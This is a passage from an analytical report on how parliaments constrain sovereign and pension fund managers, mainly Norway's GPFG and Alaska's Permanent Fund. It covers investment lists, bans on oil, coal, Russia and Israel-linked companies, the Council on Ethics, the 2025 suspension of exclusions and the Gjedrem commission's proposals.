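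The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes a regular survey of investment rules for pension funds. The survey lists each country's ceilings by type of asset, which is useful to anyone drafting a mandate. Even countries that rely on the prudent person rule usually limit how much a fund can invest in the employer that sponsors it. But the survey does not measure the effects of the rules, and a country with no formal ceilings may have a supervisor who privately discourages risk.

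### Alaska hands over its list

The Alaska Permanent Fund holds part of the state's oil revenue. The state constitution limits the fund's principal to income-producing investments "specifically designated by law". The legislators who drafted that phrase in 1976 were more worried about politics than market risk. Several state programmes lent money to farmers, fishermen and others, then sold the loans to state funds to raise cash for more lending. The drafters did not want the new fund to buy these loans too.

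The legislature wrote its first list of permitted investments in 1980, with government bonds, high-grade corporate bonds, bank deposits and some insured home mortgages. It then had to keep changing the list, adding shares in 1982 and foreign securities in 1989, and loosening the rules for bonds in 1992 and property in 1994. In 1999 it let the trustees put 5 percent of the fund into prudent investments that were not on the list, and in 2004 it raised this to 10 percent.

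In 2005 the trustees asked for a bigger change. The Alaska Legislature's *House Committee Report* (2005) includes two consulting firms' estimates of the list's effect on the fund. Without the list, they estimated, the fund could expect the same return with over 3 percent less risk, or almost 1 percentage point more return at the same risk. These figures deserve some suspicion, because the trustees who commissioned them wanted more freedom and the gains depended on assumptions about how timber, commodities, hedge-fund strategies and other assets would move in relation to shares. These correlations tend to rise in a crisis.

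The legislature could not abolish the list, because the constitution required one. Baldwin advised that the legislature could let the trustees write the list, as long as the law set standards for them to follow and included safeguards against arbitrary decisions. The legislature's own lawyer was less sure and warned that a court might still decide that only the legislature could designate investments. The legislature went ahead, and the trustees' list replaced the statutory one in January 2006.

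Alaska has therefore only partly moved to the prudent investor rule. The fund still has a list of permitted investments, but the trustees now write it by regulation and must apply the rule when they do. The current statute, as published by FindLaw, requires them to send each draft regulation to a legislative committee for comment and to report on the investments at least quarterly. The statute itself also sets a few limits. If the fund borrows, lenders must have no claim on the rest of its money. The trustees must normally diversify. They must also favour investments within Alaska, but only when these offer comparable risk and return, which addresses the worry of 1976 more directly than a list of asset types did.

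One of the trustees' regulations, *Permanent fund investments; institutional quality* in the Alaska Administrative Code, requires every investment to be of a quality that other prudent institutional investors consider acceptable. A prudence rule like this protects the fund from eccentric purchases, but not from mistakes that most large investors make together. It may even encourage managers to copy each other, since a trustee's failure is easier to defend when others have failed in the same way.

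### Choosing between a number and a judgement

An auditor with a list of holdings can tell within hours whether a fund has broken a ceiling of 5 percent. Two auditors will reach the same answer, and the manager knows it in advance. But somebody has to keep such limits up to date. Alaska's legislature changed its list of permitted investments at least six times in 22 years, and the largest technology companies have already outgrown Norges Bank's 2019 ceiling for a single company. Canada kept a ceiling of 30 percent on foreign investments until 2005, when CPP Investments still had 74 percent of its money at home. By 2026 the domestic share was 12 percent, which suggests that the old limit was far from what the managers thought best.

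A duty of prudence needs someone to judge whether the manager has met it, though it doesn't need that kind of maintenance. In a private trust the beneficiaries can sue, and a court hears expert witnesses. The citizens who own a sovereign fund would usually struggle to bring such a case. A parliament that relies on prudence therefore has to appoint someone with the skill to assess the manager's conduct, and give that person access to the records. It should also require the manager to record, before each large investment, the reasons for it and the mix of shares and bonds chosen as its benchmark, because an explanation written after a loss is much less useful.

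Most working systems combine numerical limits with a prudence standard. Numbers suit risks that do not change much with the market, such as conflicts of interest, borrowing and large stakes in one company. They also suit the overall level of risk, which is why even the Canadian and New Zealand boards state theirs as a number. Prudence is better for choices that depend on circumstances, such as whether a toll road is worth its price. A parliament with few financial experts should lean towards numbers, because a prudence standard that nobody can enforce leaves the manager free to do as it likes.

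Norway considered moving in the other direction in 2022. A committee led by Ulf Sverdrup, the director of the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs, had spent a year studying how rivalry between the great powers could affect the fund. IPE reported that the committee suggested the ministry consider a somewhat more general mandate based on principles of investment management. It wanted the ministry to feel free to depart from the index provider's decisions, and Norges Bank to feel free to depart from the index when it had financial reasons. It also proposed an independent council to examine the fund's strategy, including geopolitical questions.

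Parts of this now exist. The ministry has its Expert Council and no longer accepts every country that the index provider adds. But the mandate, as amended in November 2025, still fixes the asset split, the regional factors and the tracking-error limit instead of only stating principles. Norges Bank has not asked for more freedom, so the ministry has had little reason to loosen the mandate.

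## Setting by political decision what the fund may own

A parliament can also widen or narrow the investable universe, the set of assets the manager may hold. Shares the GPFG buys must normally be listed, but the Storting's *Innstilling fra finanskomiteen om Statens pensjonsfond 2026* (2026) mentions one small exception that lets the fund buy into an unlisted company whose board has said it intends to list.

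Legislatures usually change what a fund may own because of financial risk, national interest, sanctions against another country or disapproval of an industry. Members often mix these motives in one proposal, so it helps to ask which one they would still defend if the others did not apply. Analysts can estimate whether a ban would lower risk, but no estimate can settle whether a country ought to profit from coal.

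### National interest: keeping the money abroad

The fund's oldest restriction is the ban on Norwegian securities. It keeps domestic firms from lobbying for investment and protects the exchange rate. If the state put its oil revenue into Norwegian shares, it would have to buy kroner with foreign currency, and the stronger krone would hurt exporters. Finansdepartementet counts the ban among the principles that have stood since 1990. The index also leaves out Norwegian shares and bonds, so the ban does not affect the manager's results when they are measured against it.

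Ireland has given its fund nearly the opposite instruction. Under a 2014 law, the Ireland Strategic Investment Fund must invest commercially in ways that support economic activity and employment in Ireland. During the banking crisis, the government had directed the fund's predecessor, a reserve for future pensions, to put €20.7 billion into two failing banks. Ireland may have had few alternatives, but this is close to what the designers of Norway's fund feared. An aim such as employment also makes the manager harder to judge, because the manager can excuse a poor return by pointing to jobs. A parliament that wants domestic investment would do better to set aside a separate sum with its own target.

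### Financial risk: oil companies and unlisted assets

In November 2017, Norges Bank advised the ministry to remove all oil and gas companies from the index. Norway still had a great deal of oil in the ground, and the bank argued that the fund should not add to the state's exposure to a lasting fall in the oil price. The Storting had agreed with the government only that spring that selling these shares was a poor way to reduce that exposure.

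An expert group led by the economist Øystein Thøgersen disagreed with the bank. The group estimated that if the oil price stayed low permanently, a fund without energy shares would recover only about 1 percent of the state's lost petroleum income, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Energy Stocks in the Government Pension Fund Global* (2019). The government chose a narrower ban on companies that explore for and produce oil and gas, reasoning that their profits depend on the same things as the state's petroleum income. At the end of 2018, the index provider's list included 134 such companies, worth about NOK 70 billion. Parliament adopted the plan on 12 June 2019, according to Reuters' *Norway wealth fund to map phasing out of oil companies from investments* (2019).

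The financial case for this ban was weak. If selling every energy share would recover 1 percent of the loss, selling the shares of fewer than half of the companies would presumably recover less. The state had much larger oil investments that it could have reduced. *Norway Fund to Sell E&P Firms* (Fouche and Solsvik, 2019) reported that the state had no plans to sell its stake in the oil company Equinor or its direct holdings in Norwegian fields. The fund also kept Shell, ExxonMobil and other companies that both produce and refine oil.

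The definition of upstream oil and gas companies changed before any selling plan was in place, because FTSE Russell reorganised its industry codes. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance had to choose which of the new categories matched the Storting's decision. In its *Decision on the definition of upstream oil and gas companies in the GPFG* (2019), the ministry chose "Oil: Crude Producers", which contained 95 companies worth about NOK 54 billion, or 0.8 percent of the share index.

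In the same year, the ministry widened the range of assets the fund may own. It proposed letting Norges Bank buy unlisted renewable-energy infrastructure as part of the fund's environmental investments, which the mandate now caps at 2 percent of the fund. As with property, there is no index that a manager could copy cheaply, so the ministry did not change the benchmark.

The ministry has repeatedly refused to do the same for unlisted companies. It turned the bank down in 2018 and again in April 2024, when, IPE reported, the finance minister said a new expert council would study the question. The ministry's remarks about property suggest that it refused because returns on unlisted assets are hard to measure and depend heavily on which ones the manager picks, so parliament would find it harder to tell skill from luck. A small cap would limit the possible loss but do little to make the manager's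 skill easier to judge. The tracking-error limit doesn't explain the refusals, since it left ample room for a small allocation.

### Disapproval: coal and fossil fuels

The Storting decided unanimously in 2015 to take the fund out of coal. An expert group led by Martin Skancke had recommended judging companies by their greenhouse gas emissions, whatever their industry. The finance committee accepted this and added a rule specifically for coal, according to the Storting's translation of the committee's report. The rule covers mining companies and power producers that get at least 30 percent of their revenue from coal or base at least 30 percent of their activities on it. The finance minister, Siv Jensen, had estimated that a 30 percent threshold would affect 50 to 75 companies, worth NOK 35–40 billion.

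The committee described its motive as ethical and said in the same report that the fund must not be an instrument of climate policy. The two positions are compatible if the aim is to avoid profiting from coal, whether or not the sale reduces emissions.

A percentage threshold also lets large companies earn more from coal than small ones. The fund can keep a company that earns NOK 25 billion of its NOK 100 billion revenue from coal, but must exclude one that earns NOK 0.4 billion out of NOK 1 billion. In 2019 Norway added absolute limits of 20 million tonnes of thermal coal a year and 10,000 megawatts of coal-fired capacity. In 2026 members from two left-wing parties still proposed lowering the percentage threshold to 5 percent, citing a finding that the fund had NOK 142.8 billion in companies with coal projects.

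Ireland's Fossil Fuel Divestment Act of 2018 goes further, requiring the country's investment fund to sell its holdings in companies that earn 20 percent or more of their turnover from exploring for, extracting or refining fossil fuels. At the time the fund had about €318 million in some 150 such companies. The rule covers the big integrated oil companies that Norway kept, which makes sense because Ireland's parliament objected to the product, while Norway's ministry argued about the oil price. Ireland also put its threshold in a statute, so changing it requires another act. Norway's coal threshold is in guidelines that the ministry can update, and the Storting asked for the practice to develop as energy production changed.

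### Sanctions: Russia

On 27 February 2022, three days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Norway's government announced that the fund would sell its Russian investments. The ministry told Norges Bank to freeze them and prepare a plan for the sale. No UN or EU sanctions package required this, and nobody assessed the companies one by one.

The fund held Russian assets worth roughly NOK 25 billion at the end of 2021. By the time the bank could have started selling, the Moscow exchange had suspended share trading and Russia's central bank had barred foreigners from selling Russian securities, so the fund still owned the shares and could not sell them.

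On 19 December 2024 the ministry added to the mandate a permanent ban on securities issued by the Russian state or Russian companies, anything denominated in roubles, and property and infrastructure in Russia. A rule like this should distinguish a ban on new purchases, which can take effect the same day, from a duty to sell, which depends on finding a buyer. Otherwise the manager breaks the mandate through no fault of its own.

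### The votes of 2025

In June 2025 the Storting voted 88 to 16 against ordering the fund to sell its holdings in companies with activities in the occupied Palestinian territories, according to *Norway refuses to toughen investment rules in Israeli companies*. Francesca Albanese, a UN special rapporteur, had estimated that the fund held 121.5 billion dollars, or 6.9 percent of its value, in companies she considered complicit in violations there. In The New Arab's *Norway set to reject calls for blanket ban by wealth fund*, a person familiar with the finance committee's thinking said that a company should not be excluded just for selling a generic product that settlers happen to buy, but that surveillance equipment made for settlers would be a different matter.

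The question returned on 4 November, when members put forward 25 proposals. The official record, Storting (2025), gives these results for six of them:

| Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Remove Israel from the universe until the occupation ends | 17 | 84 |
| Sell all Israeli companies as soon as possible | 17 | 85 |
| Sell companies that help maintain the occupation | 16 | 86 |
| Sell companies the UN has linked to grave violations, with exceptions | 15 | 87 |
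| Keep the fund broadly diversified and global | 87 | 15 |
| Pause new exclusions under the ethical guidelines | 85 | 17 |

The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, wanted the pause because the fund's ethics council was about to examine some of the world's largest technology companies. He feared the fund would have to sell its shares in Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet over their work for the Israeli government, according to The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund's ethics rules* (2025). The United States had already objected when the fund sold its shares in Caterpillar, whose bulldozers Israel had used in the Palestinian territories.

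Kirsti Bergstø of the Socialist Left replied that shielding technology companies from exclusion itself politicised the fund. Jørgen Kristiansen of the Christian Democrats argued that the fund excludes companies and never countries, and that foreigners would see a ban on Israel as foreign policy. His warning about foreign perceptions is reasonable, but the fund had excluded a whole country, Russia, in 2022. The majority probably saw the two cases differently because Norway's allies were also acting against Russia, which made retaliation unlikely.

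Parliament let the fund keep investing in Israel, but the manager, Norges Bank, had already sold much of what it held there. The number of Israeli companies in the fund fell from 76 at the end of 2023 to 33 by the time of the debate. Norges Bank made most of those sales on its own authority, and only seven followed advice from the ethics council. A legislature that rejects a ban should still ask what the manager is selling under its general powers.

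### Changing the index, the universe or both

Suppose a parliament bans oil producers that make up 0.8 percent of the share index, or 0.56 percent of a fund with 70 percent in shares. The next year they return 35 percent and all other shares return 10 percent. Missing those gains costs the owner 0.14 percentage points, which is about NOK 30 billion for a fund as large as the GPFG. The effect on the manager's results depends on which rule parliament changed:

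| What parliament changes | May the manager hold the shares? | Measured active return |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted holdings only | No | −0.14 points |
| Index only | Yes | 0 if it sells them, +0.14 if it keeps them |
| Both | No | 0 |

If parliament changes the permitted holdings but not the benchmark index, the manager gets the blame for a loss it could not avoid, or the credit for a lucky gain. Norway changed both for oil producers, which is fairer to the manager, but the cost of the ban then disappears from the comparison with the benchmark. The ministry should therefore also publish what the index would have returned without the ban. Changing only the index suits an owner who no longer wants to hold an asset by default but trusts the manager to buy it for a good reason.

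The choice matters even more when a ban is large. The seven most valuable companies made up 16 percent of the share index in November 2025, or about 11 percent of the whole benchmark. If the gap between their return and that of other shares has a volatility of 15 percent, a fund barred from owning them would have a tracking error of about 1.7 points against an unchanged index. The ban alone would therefore put the manager over the 1.25-point limit.

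### How to judge a proposal

A parliament should ask for an estimate of the effect on risk and return before it votes. Henrik Asheim of the Conservatives told the Storting that the fund would have been worth NOK 1,140 billion less if it had not owned the seven companies over the previous five years. Those were five exceptionally good years for the companies, so the figure does not predict what a ban would cost. The 1.7 points are more useful, because they mean that the fund would trail the broad market by more than about NOK 360 billion in roughly one year out of six, and beat it by as much equally often.

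For a small ban the range is much narrower. If the gap between oil producers' returns and those of other shares has a volatility of 25 percent, the ban in the example raises or lowers the fund's return by about NOK 30 billion in an ordinary year. Finansdepartementet says that limiting, for non-financial reasons, what the fund may own worsens the balance between expected return and risk. This is right in principle, but the effect of a ban this size is too small to detect in the results.

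The members should then decide whether to change the index as well, and who will settle the definition if an index provider redraws its categories. They also have to allow time for selling. The ministry phased out the oil producers, which let the manager spread out its trades, but the public proposal in March gave other investors months of warning. An urgent order avoids that warning but may come after the buyers have left, as it did in Russia.

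Finally, the decision needs a review date. In 2015 the Storting asked the government to report on the coal rule in the spring of 2017. In 2019 the ministry promised to assess how well the oil ban worked but set no date. The ban is meant to protect the state against the risk from its oil in the ground, and that reason gets weaker every year as Norway extracts the oil. The ministry expected about 60 percent of the remaining petroleum value to be extracted within roughly a decade, so around 2030 would be a natural time to reconsider the ban.

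### Does each ban invite the next?

Opponents of bans fear that every concession makes the next demand harder to refuse. Tom Staahle of the Progress Party told the Storting that the fund is a financial tool, not a campaign organisation. What followed the Russian ban supports the opponents to some extent. In 2026, members from the Socialist Left and Red parties proposed a clause that copied the ban almost word for word, with Israel in place of Russia. Other members' proposals that year concerned coal and the fund's dependence on the United States.

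Supporters of such rules reply that the money belongs to the public, whose elected representatives may decide what they are unwilling to own. Bergstø pointed out that the fund had grown enormously during more than 20 years of ethical rules. This shows that the fund can grow under such rules, but not that they cost nothing, since it would have grown without them too.

So far, bans have led to many more proposals than new bans. The Israeli proposals in November lost by about five to one. A ban can also be undone. In October 2026 a government-appointed committee led by Svein Gjedrem, a former central bank governor, proposed letting the fund invest in companies that make nuclear weapons for the United States, Britain and France, according to *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (Tveitdal, 2026). *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026) described the critics'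 reaction as furious.

Several small bans together may also cost less than their opponents expect. Ten bans like the one on oil producers would change the fund's value by about NOK 95 billion in an ordinary year if their effects were unrelated, because some would offset others. If all ten groups of shares rose and fell together, the change would be about NOK 300 billion. A parliament should therefore ask for the combined effect of all its bans each time it considers another.

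Bans on whole countries are the hardest to limit, because Norway has no written test for when the fund should be barred from investing in a country. If the Storting had adopted one after Russia invaded Ukraine, its members could have argued in 2025 about whether Israel met it, instead of having to argue about whether Israel was like Russia.

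## Excluding companies under written ethical rules

Norway has had a written test for excluding companies from the GPFG since 2004, though it has none for countries. The Council on Ethics, a small group of experts, investigated companies in the fund and recommended which ones to exclude. The Ministry of Finance made the decisions until 2015, when Norges Bank took over. The Storting suspended this arrangement in November 2025, twelve days after the finance minister called for a review.

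### Products and conduct

The ethical guidelines set criteria for what companies make and how they behave. The product criteria cover tobacco, recreational cannabis, coal above certain limits, and weapons whose normal use violates basic humanitarian principles, such as nuclear and chemical weapons, cluster munitions and landmines. The conduct criteria cover serious human rights abuses, violations of people's rights in war, some arms sales, severe environmental damage, unacceptable greenhouse gas emissions, and corruption and other serious financial crime.

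Under the old rules, a company that made a banned product had to be excluded. Exclusion for conduct was optional, and was allowed only if there was an "unacceptable risk" that the company would contribute to a serious violation or commit one itself. The aim was to avoid future involvement, not to punish past behaviour, so a company could return if it changed. Norges Bank lifted 20 exclusions between 2015 and 2025, according to the Council on Ethics' *The Council's activities, 2015–2025*.

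Even the product exclusions took some judgement, though the same review describes them as following "almost automatically" from political decisions. A nuclear weapon has hundreds of specially made components, and in 2017 the council hired an expert to help decide which should count. Submarines built to carry such weapons did not count until the guidelines were revised in 2021. ForUM (2025), a network of Norwegian civil society groups, complained that the fund still held seven companies with direct links to nuclear weapons or their launch platforms.

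| Criterion | What someone has to establish | Room for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco and cannabis | Whether the company, or one it controls, makes the product | Very little |
| Coal | Whether revenue, output or capacity passes a stated limit | Very little |
| Nuclear weapons | Whether the company makes a key component or a delivery system | Some |
| Financial crime | Whether the company's controls will prevent new cases | A lot |
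| Human rights and environment | How serious the harm is and whether it will continue | A lot |
| War and conflict | How closely the company is tied to what a state or army does | Most of all |

### How Caterpillar left the fund

The council had nine staff in 2025 and a budget of NOK 20.3 million, about one krone for every million in the fund. The Council on Ethics' *Annual Report 2025* describes how they monitored some 7,200 companies. Two outside services scanned news and company information, one for banned products and one for bad conduct. The council also followed databases and received tips from organisations and individuals.

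This kind of monitoring covers some companies better than others. More than half of the companies in the fund are Asian, but the monitoring services concentrate on large Western firms because most of their customers care more about those. The council is probably more likely to notice a company in a country with a free press than an equally bad one elsewhere.

For each conduct case, the council first asked how serious the violation was, how closely the company was connected to it and how likely it was to continue. Most cases ended there or soon afterwards. Of the 261 new cases in 2025, the council had closed 174 by the end of the year without advising or informing the bank, and only eight had led to a recommendation to exclude. In the cases it pursued, the council sent the company questions, talked to experts and sometimes paid for on-site investigations. A company at risk of exclusion for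 its conduct could comment on a draft of the recommendation.

Caterpillar, the American construction machinery maker, was a difficult case. It supplied bulldozers through the US authorities. The bulldozers were then modified for military use, and Israeli forces used them to destroy Palestinian property. The Council on Ethics' *Work under the various criteria* describes this destruction as widespread and illegal. In deciding which links to the occupation justified exclusion, the council considered how much the company's product mattered to the violation, whether the company had adapted it for that use, and whether the connection was continuing.

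Caterpillar could argue that it was several steps removed from the demolitions and that its machines had many ordinary uses. But an army can't easily demolish buildings on that scale without heavy machinery, and by 2025 anyone could have foreseen how the army would use more machines. A government committee had written in 2020 that the connection between a company and a violation could be looser when the violation was particularly serious and foreseeable. The council's conclusion was therefore defensible, but another careful group could have applied the same text and kept the shares.

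The council also investigated companies that sold weapons used in Gaza, but recommended no exclusions under the criterion for arms sales because either the guidelines did not cover that type of equipment or the deliveries had stopped. The fund had already dropped several of the relevant arms makers for other reasons, which were usually easier to prove. For example, Norges Bank had excluded General Dynamics in 2024 for making key parts for nuclear weapons.

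The council sent its recommendation on Caterpillar to Norges Bank on 2 July 2025. Before excluding any company, the bank had to consider whether it could achieve more as a shareholder, by voting and talking to management. It published its decision to exclude Caterpillar, with the council's reasons, on 25 August, 54 days after the recommendation. The four exclusions announced separately that year took roughly five to seven months. Political pressure probably sped up the bank's decision, but the council had given its advice before the August row described below.

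Between 2015 and 2025 the bank followed the council's advice to exclude companies in at least 84 percent of the cases it decided. It excluded 88 companies, placed seven under observation instead, and chose to engage with ten that the council had wanted either excluded or observed. In 2025 it kept the mining companies Rio Tinto and South32, which the council wanted to exclude for environmental damage, and took responsibility for pressing them to improve.

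### What the exclusions cost

At the end of 2025, 115 companies were excluded from the fund on the council's recommendation. Norges Bank had excluded another 65 under the coal criterion, for which it needed no advice.

Norges Bank has compared its share index with one that still contains the excluded companies, and has estimated the cost of exclusion at a few hundredths of a percentage point a year. Three hundredths of a point on the index's NOK 15,355 billion in shares would be about NOK 4.6 billion. These estimates depend heavily on the period, because a few good years for arms makers or bad ones for tobacco can change them.

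The cost has been low mainly because the excluded companies were small compared with the fund. Bank Hapoalim, one of the five Israeli banks excluded along with Caterpillar, accounted for NOK 2.5 billion of the fund at the end of 2024. If its shares had doubled after the sale, the fund would have missed a gain of about 0.01 percent of its value. Excluding a large American technology company could have a much larger effect. If the company made up 3 percent of the fund, and the difference between its return and the rest of the fund's had a volatility of 25 percent, excluding it would typically raise or lower the fund's annual return by 0.75 percentage points, or about NOK 160 billion.

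Like the oil producers, excluded companies leave the benchmark index, as the Norwegian Ministry of Finance explains in its mandate for the 2025 review. The cost of excluding them therefore doesn't show in the manager's results.

### How the system broke down

The fund's Israeli investments became a major issue in the 2025 election campaign. In August the newspaper Aftenposten revealed that the fund owned part of a company that maintained warplanes used in Gaza (Wergeland and Lydersen, 2026, *Ny rapport om oljefond-etikk*). Kirsti Bergstø, the leader of the Socialist Left, promised not to negotiate a budget with the Labour Party until the fund had sold its shares in several companies. Later that month the bank announced that it had excluded Caterpillar and the five banks.

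The US State Department said it was very concerned about the exclusion of Caterpillar. Norway had tried to prevent such reactions. In 2013 an expert group led by the economist Elroy Dimson proposed merging the council into NBIM, as IPE reported. Finance minister Siv Jensen then planned to disband the council and give the bank the power to exclude companies, partly so that foreigners would not see exclusions as political, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway's Pension Fund Global to shift exclusion powers to Norges Bank*. The council survived, and only the power to exclude companies moved to the bank. The reaction to the Caterpillar exclusion suggests that foreign governments care little about which Norwegian institution makes the decision.

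Retaliation was a serious risk because so much of the fund was in the United States. Bache, the central bank's governor, warned in a speech that some parts of the fund's management might strengthen confidence in it at home while weakening its position abroad. Devdiscourse quotes the speech in *Norway's wealth fund grapples with conflicting ethics expectations at home and abroad*.

Finance minister Stoltenberg called for a review on 23 October, and on 4 November the Storting voted for the review and the pause in new exclusions. The Conservatives, the Progress Party, the Christian Democrats and the Centre Party supported the government's proposal. *Hva skjer med Oljefondets investeringer?*, by the anti-nuclear-weapons campaign ICAN Norge, objects that the pause bypassed the normal committee process.

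Finansdepartementet's *Midlertidige endringer av det etiske rammeverket mv. for Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2025) set out temporary guidelines three days later. The criteria did not change. The council still looks for companies that meet them, but it can only inform the bank, which is not allowed to exclude companies. The bank can talk to the company, vote its shares or sell them under its ordinary investment powers. It must also react faster when the conditions for investing in a country change suddenly, for example because of war.

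The council, Etikkrådet, decided to keep its old threshold for contacting the bank. Its plan, *Virksomhetsplan for 2026* (2026), describes sending risk assessments much like the earlier recommendations, but the public can't read them. Eleven of the 19 recommendations from 2025 had no published decision, and any that the bank had not decided by 7 November became information only. The 2025 recommendations also concerned mining, oil operations, nuclear weapons and cannabis, so the pause affected much more than the technology companies that worried Stoltenberg.

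The temporary rules also give the bank a financial reason to keep the largest companies. When the bank sells its shares in a company under its ordinary powers, the company stays in the benchmark index, so the sale counts as active management. Selling the technology company in the example would create a tracking error of 0.75 percentage points, three-fifths of the manager's limit, while selling a small Israeli bank would use almost none of the limit.

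Cecilie Hellestveit, the council's expert on the law of war, resigned within days of the suspension. Bjørnar Moxnes of the Red party later complained that the fund's Israeli shareholdings had grown twice as fast as the rest of the fund in the first half of 2026, while the council could not recommend selling any of them. Wergeland and Lydersen note that the growth came from rising share prices and that the number of Israeli companies in the fund has fallen.

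### What the Gjedrem commission proposed

The government appointed a nine-member commission, chaired by Svein Gjedrem, to carry out the review. In its instructions, the government drew attention to rivalry between the great powers and warned that the fund could hardly remain a global index fund if it could not own the world's largest companies. The commission delivered its report, *Responsible Financial Management* (NOU 2026: 11), on 15 October 2026.

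*Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (Norwegian School of Economics, 2026) summarises the main proposals. The council would remain independent and continue to assess the risk of serious violations, but it would not recommend what to do about them. Norges Bank would choose the response. It would usually try to influence the company first, and could exclude it if that failed. The bank would also plan and rehearse its response to conflicts that turn into wars.

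The commission wants to keep the coal and climate criteria as they are. Tveitdal reports that it would also let financial considerations outweigh ethical ones in some cases, because extensive exclusions could limit the fund's opportunities and reduce its long-term return. This is probably a larger change than the new division of work, because ethical assessments under the old system were supposed to be independent of financial and political considerations.

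The proposal on nuclear weapons attracted the most attention. The fund would still avoid companies that make them, except those from recognised nuclear-weapon states allied with Norway, namely the United States, Britain and France. The commission argues that NATO's nuclear protection has become more important and that these companies make weapons Norway needs for its defence.

At the end of 2025, 14 companies were on the exclusion list for nuclear weapons. Twelve were American, British or French, including Lockheed Martin, BAE Systems and Safran, and these could become eligible again. Larsen & Toubro is Indian and would stay excluded. Airbus has its headquarters in France but its legal seat in the Netherlands, which is not a nuclear-weapon state, so whoever drafts the exception will have to define a company's home country. They should also decide what happens if an alliance ends, since the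 fund might then have to sell its shares in some very large companies during a diplomatic crisis.

### Supporters, critics and the consultation

Stoltenberg did not commit to any of the proposals, but he called it a paradox that Norway relies on NATO's nuclear deterrent while its fund can't invest in the companies that supply it. Henrik Asheim of the Conservatives agreed that this was a paradox. His party called the report a good starting point, according to Norway's News in English. Hans Andreas Limi of the Progress Party was more enthusiastic, and thought it made no sense to buy defence equipment from companies that the fund could not own. Skurdal (2026) counts three leading Norwegian newspapers, VG, Dagens Næringsliv and Aftenposten, among the supporters in *Slaget står i Ap*, an editorial in the left-wing newspaper Klassekampen.

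The parties on the left strongly opposed the proposals. Oda Indgaard of the Greens told the news agency NTB that they would mean a complete ethical collapse (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Sterke reaksjoner på foreslåtte etiske endringer i oljefondet*, 2026). Bergstø argued that the world needed nuclear disarmament, not more investment in weapons of mass destruction. The Liberals, a centrist party, also found the nuclear proposal highly problematic. The Norwegian Red Cross warned that investing in such weapons would signal to the world that they are acceptable.

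The supporters' consistency argument has some force, since Norway does depend on these weapons for its security. But the original rule's test was whether a weapon violates humanitarian principles in normal use, which doesn't depend on who owns it. Limi insists that the fund must not be an instrument of foreign policy, yet an exception for allies would make one of the fund's ethical rules depend directly on Norway's alliances. A parliament that wants the exception could defend it more honestly as a decision about national security.

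Hellestveit and a former chair of the council, Johan H. Andresen, oppose the changes to the council itself. Hellestveit calls 20 years of the open model a great success. The model also had influence outside Norway, and GlobalCapital's *Norway faces up to the price of principles* reports that the guidelines and the council's work have guided hundreds of other investors. But the old system had critics on the same side of the debate. In *Helhetlig gjennomgang og styrking av det etiske rammeverket for SPU* (2025), written three weeks before the suspension, ForUM complained of inconsistent assessments and high thresholds and asked for a full review.

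Labour is divided. Its youth leader, Fawzi Warsame, and the party veteran Raymond Johansen criticised the nuclear proposal, and Skurdal expects resistance from much of the trade union movement. The prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, promised a public consultation before the government forms a view and puts a proposal to the Storting. The temporary guidelines apply until a new framework is in place. Stoltenberg has told the trade union confederation LO that the new framework, from 2027, will be based on UN and OECD standards for responsible business, according to LO's *Responsible asset management* (2026).

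The parties that voted for the suspension could probably form a majority for the commission's main ideas. But Labour relies on the Socialist Left and the Greens to pass its budgets, and both have attacked the report, so the government may drop some of the proposals to keep their support.

### Who should judge

For tobacco, cannabis and coal, it matters little who applies the rule, as long as they have good company data. Norges Bank already handles coal exclusions on its own, and much of the work could be automated. A parliament should focus on the definitions and let the manager apply them.

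Conduct cases need a judgement about the violation and a decision about how to respond, and there is a reasonable argument for separating the two. The council knows a great deal about human rights and the law of war but less about how much influence the fund has with a particular board, and the old rules did not allow it to recommend engagement. The bank meets company managers regularly and can follow up over several years.

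But the bank already had the final decision, so the commission's proposal would mainly remove the council's public advice. When the bank kept Rio Tinto, anyone could see that the council had recommended exclusion and ask the bank to explain its decision. The commission wants the bank to keep publishing which companies it excludes and why, but this would not cover the companies it decides to keep. Skurdal warns that the proposals would increase secrecy.

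A parliament that adopts this model should require the bank to publish each finding of unacceptable risk and its own response, if necessary after a delay that lets confidential talks finish. Engagement also needs a deadline, perhaps two years, because a company could otherwise stay in the fund indefinitely by attending meetings. After the deadline, the bank must either exclude the company or explain what has improved.

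Den norske helsingforskomité, a human rights organisation, asks for screening before the fund buys a company in its submission to the commission, *Etisk rammeverk Statens pensjonsfond utland*. Screening would avoid some embarrassing discoveries, but the council would need far more than nine staff to properly investigate every company added to the index. A quick check for banned products and the worst conflict zones is more realistic.

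### When a rule becomes too expensive

Norway's guidelines lasted while they excluded companies the fund could easily do without. The Storting suspended the guidelines over the prospect of losing some of the largest companies in the index and facing American retaliation. In *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?*, Tollersrud (2026) asks whether a welfare state so dependent on the fund can still afford high ethical standards. The small cost of past exclusions doesn't settle that question, because the technology companies the fund might now lose are much larger.

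Putting the guidelines into a statute would have slowed the suspension but probably not prevented it, since the vote was 85 to 17. It would be more useful to decide in advance what happens when an exclusion is very expensive. Parliament could require its own approval before the bank excludes any company that makes up more than, say, 1 percent of the index, and keep the ordinary rules for the rest. But members would then vote on a named company, probably under pressure from its home government, and large companies would get a protection that small ones lack.

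Parliament could also limit the combined effect of all exclusions, measured as the tracking error between the fund's index and the same index without exclusions. A limit of 0.5 percentage points would allow a gap of about NOK 106 billion in an ordinary year. With the volatility assumed earlier, the bank would have room to exclude one company worth 2 percent of the fund if there were no other exclusions. If a recommended exclusion would break the limit, the bank would have to keep the company for the time being, and parliament would have to decide whether to raise the limit.

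Many supporters of ethical rules would dislike putting a price on them in this way. But the Storting's members would have to discuss that price before they knew which company was involved, and a dispute over one large technology company would not stop the council's work on forced labour or rainforest mining.

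## Checking compliance independently and by machine

An owner who sets limits also needs a way to find out when the manager has broken them. Several bodies check the GPFG's manager, but most start from figures the manager produced.

### Who checks, and with whose figures

Norges Bank's Supervisory Council (2026) describes the bank's own controls in its yearly report to the Storting. The controls follow a model common in finance. Department managers are responsible for keeping their own work within the rules. Separate risk, compliance and security units monitor them, and an internal audit unit that answers to the Executive Board examines the whole arrangement. The people in these units are usually the first to see a problem, but they work for the organisation they are checking.

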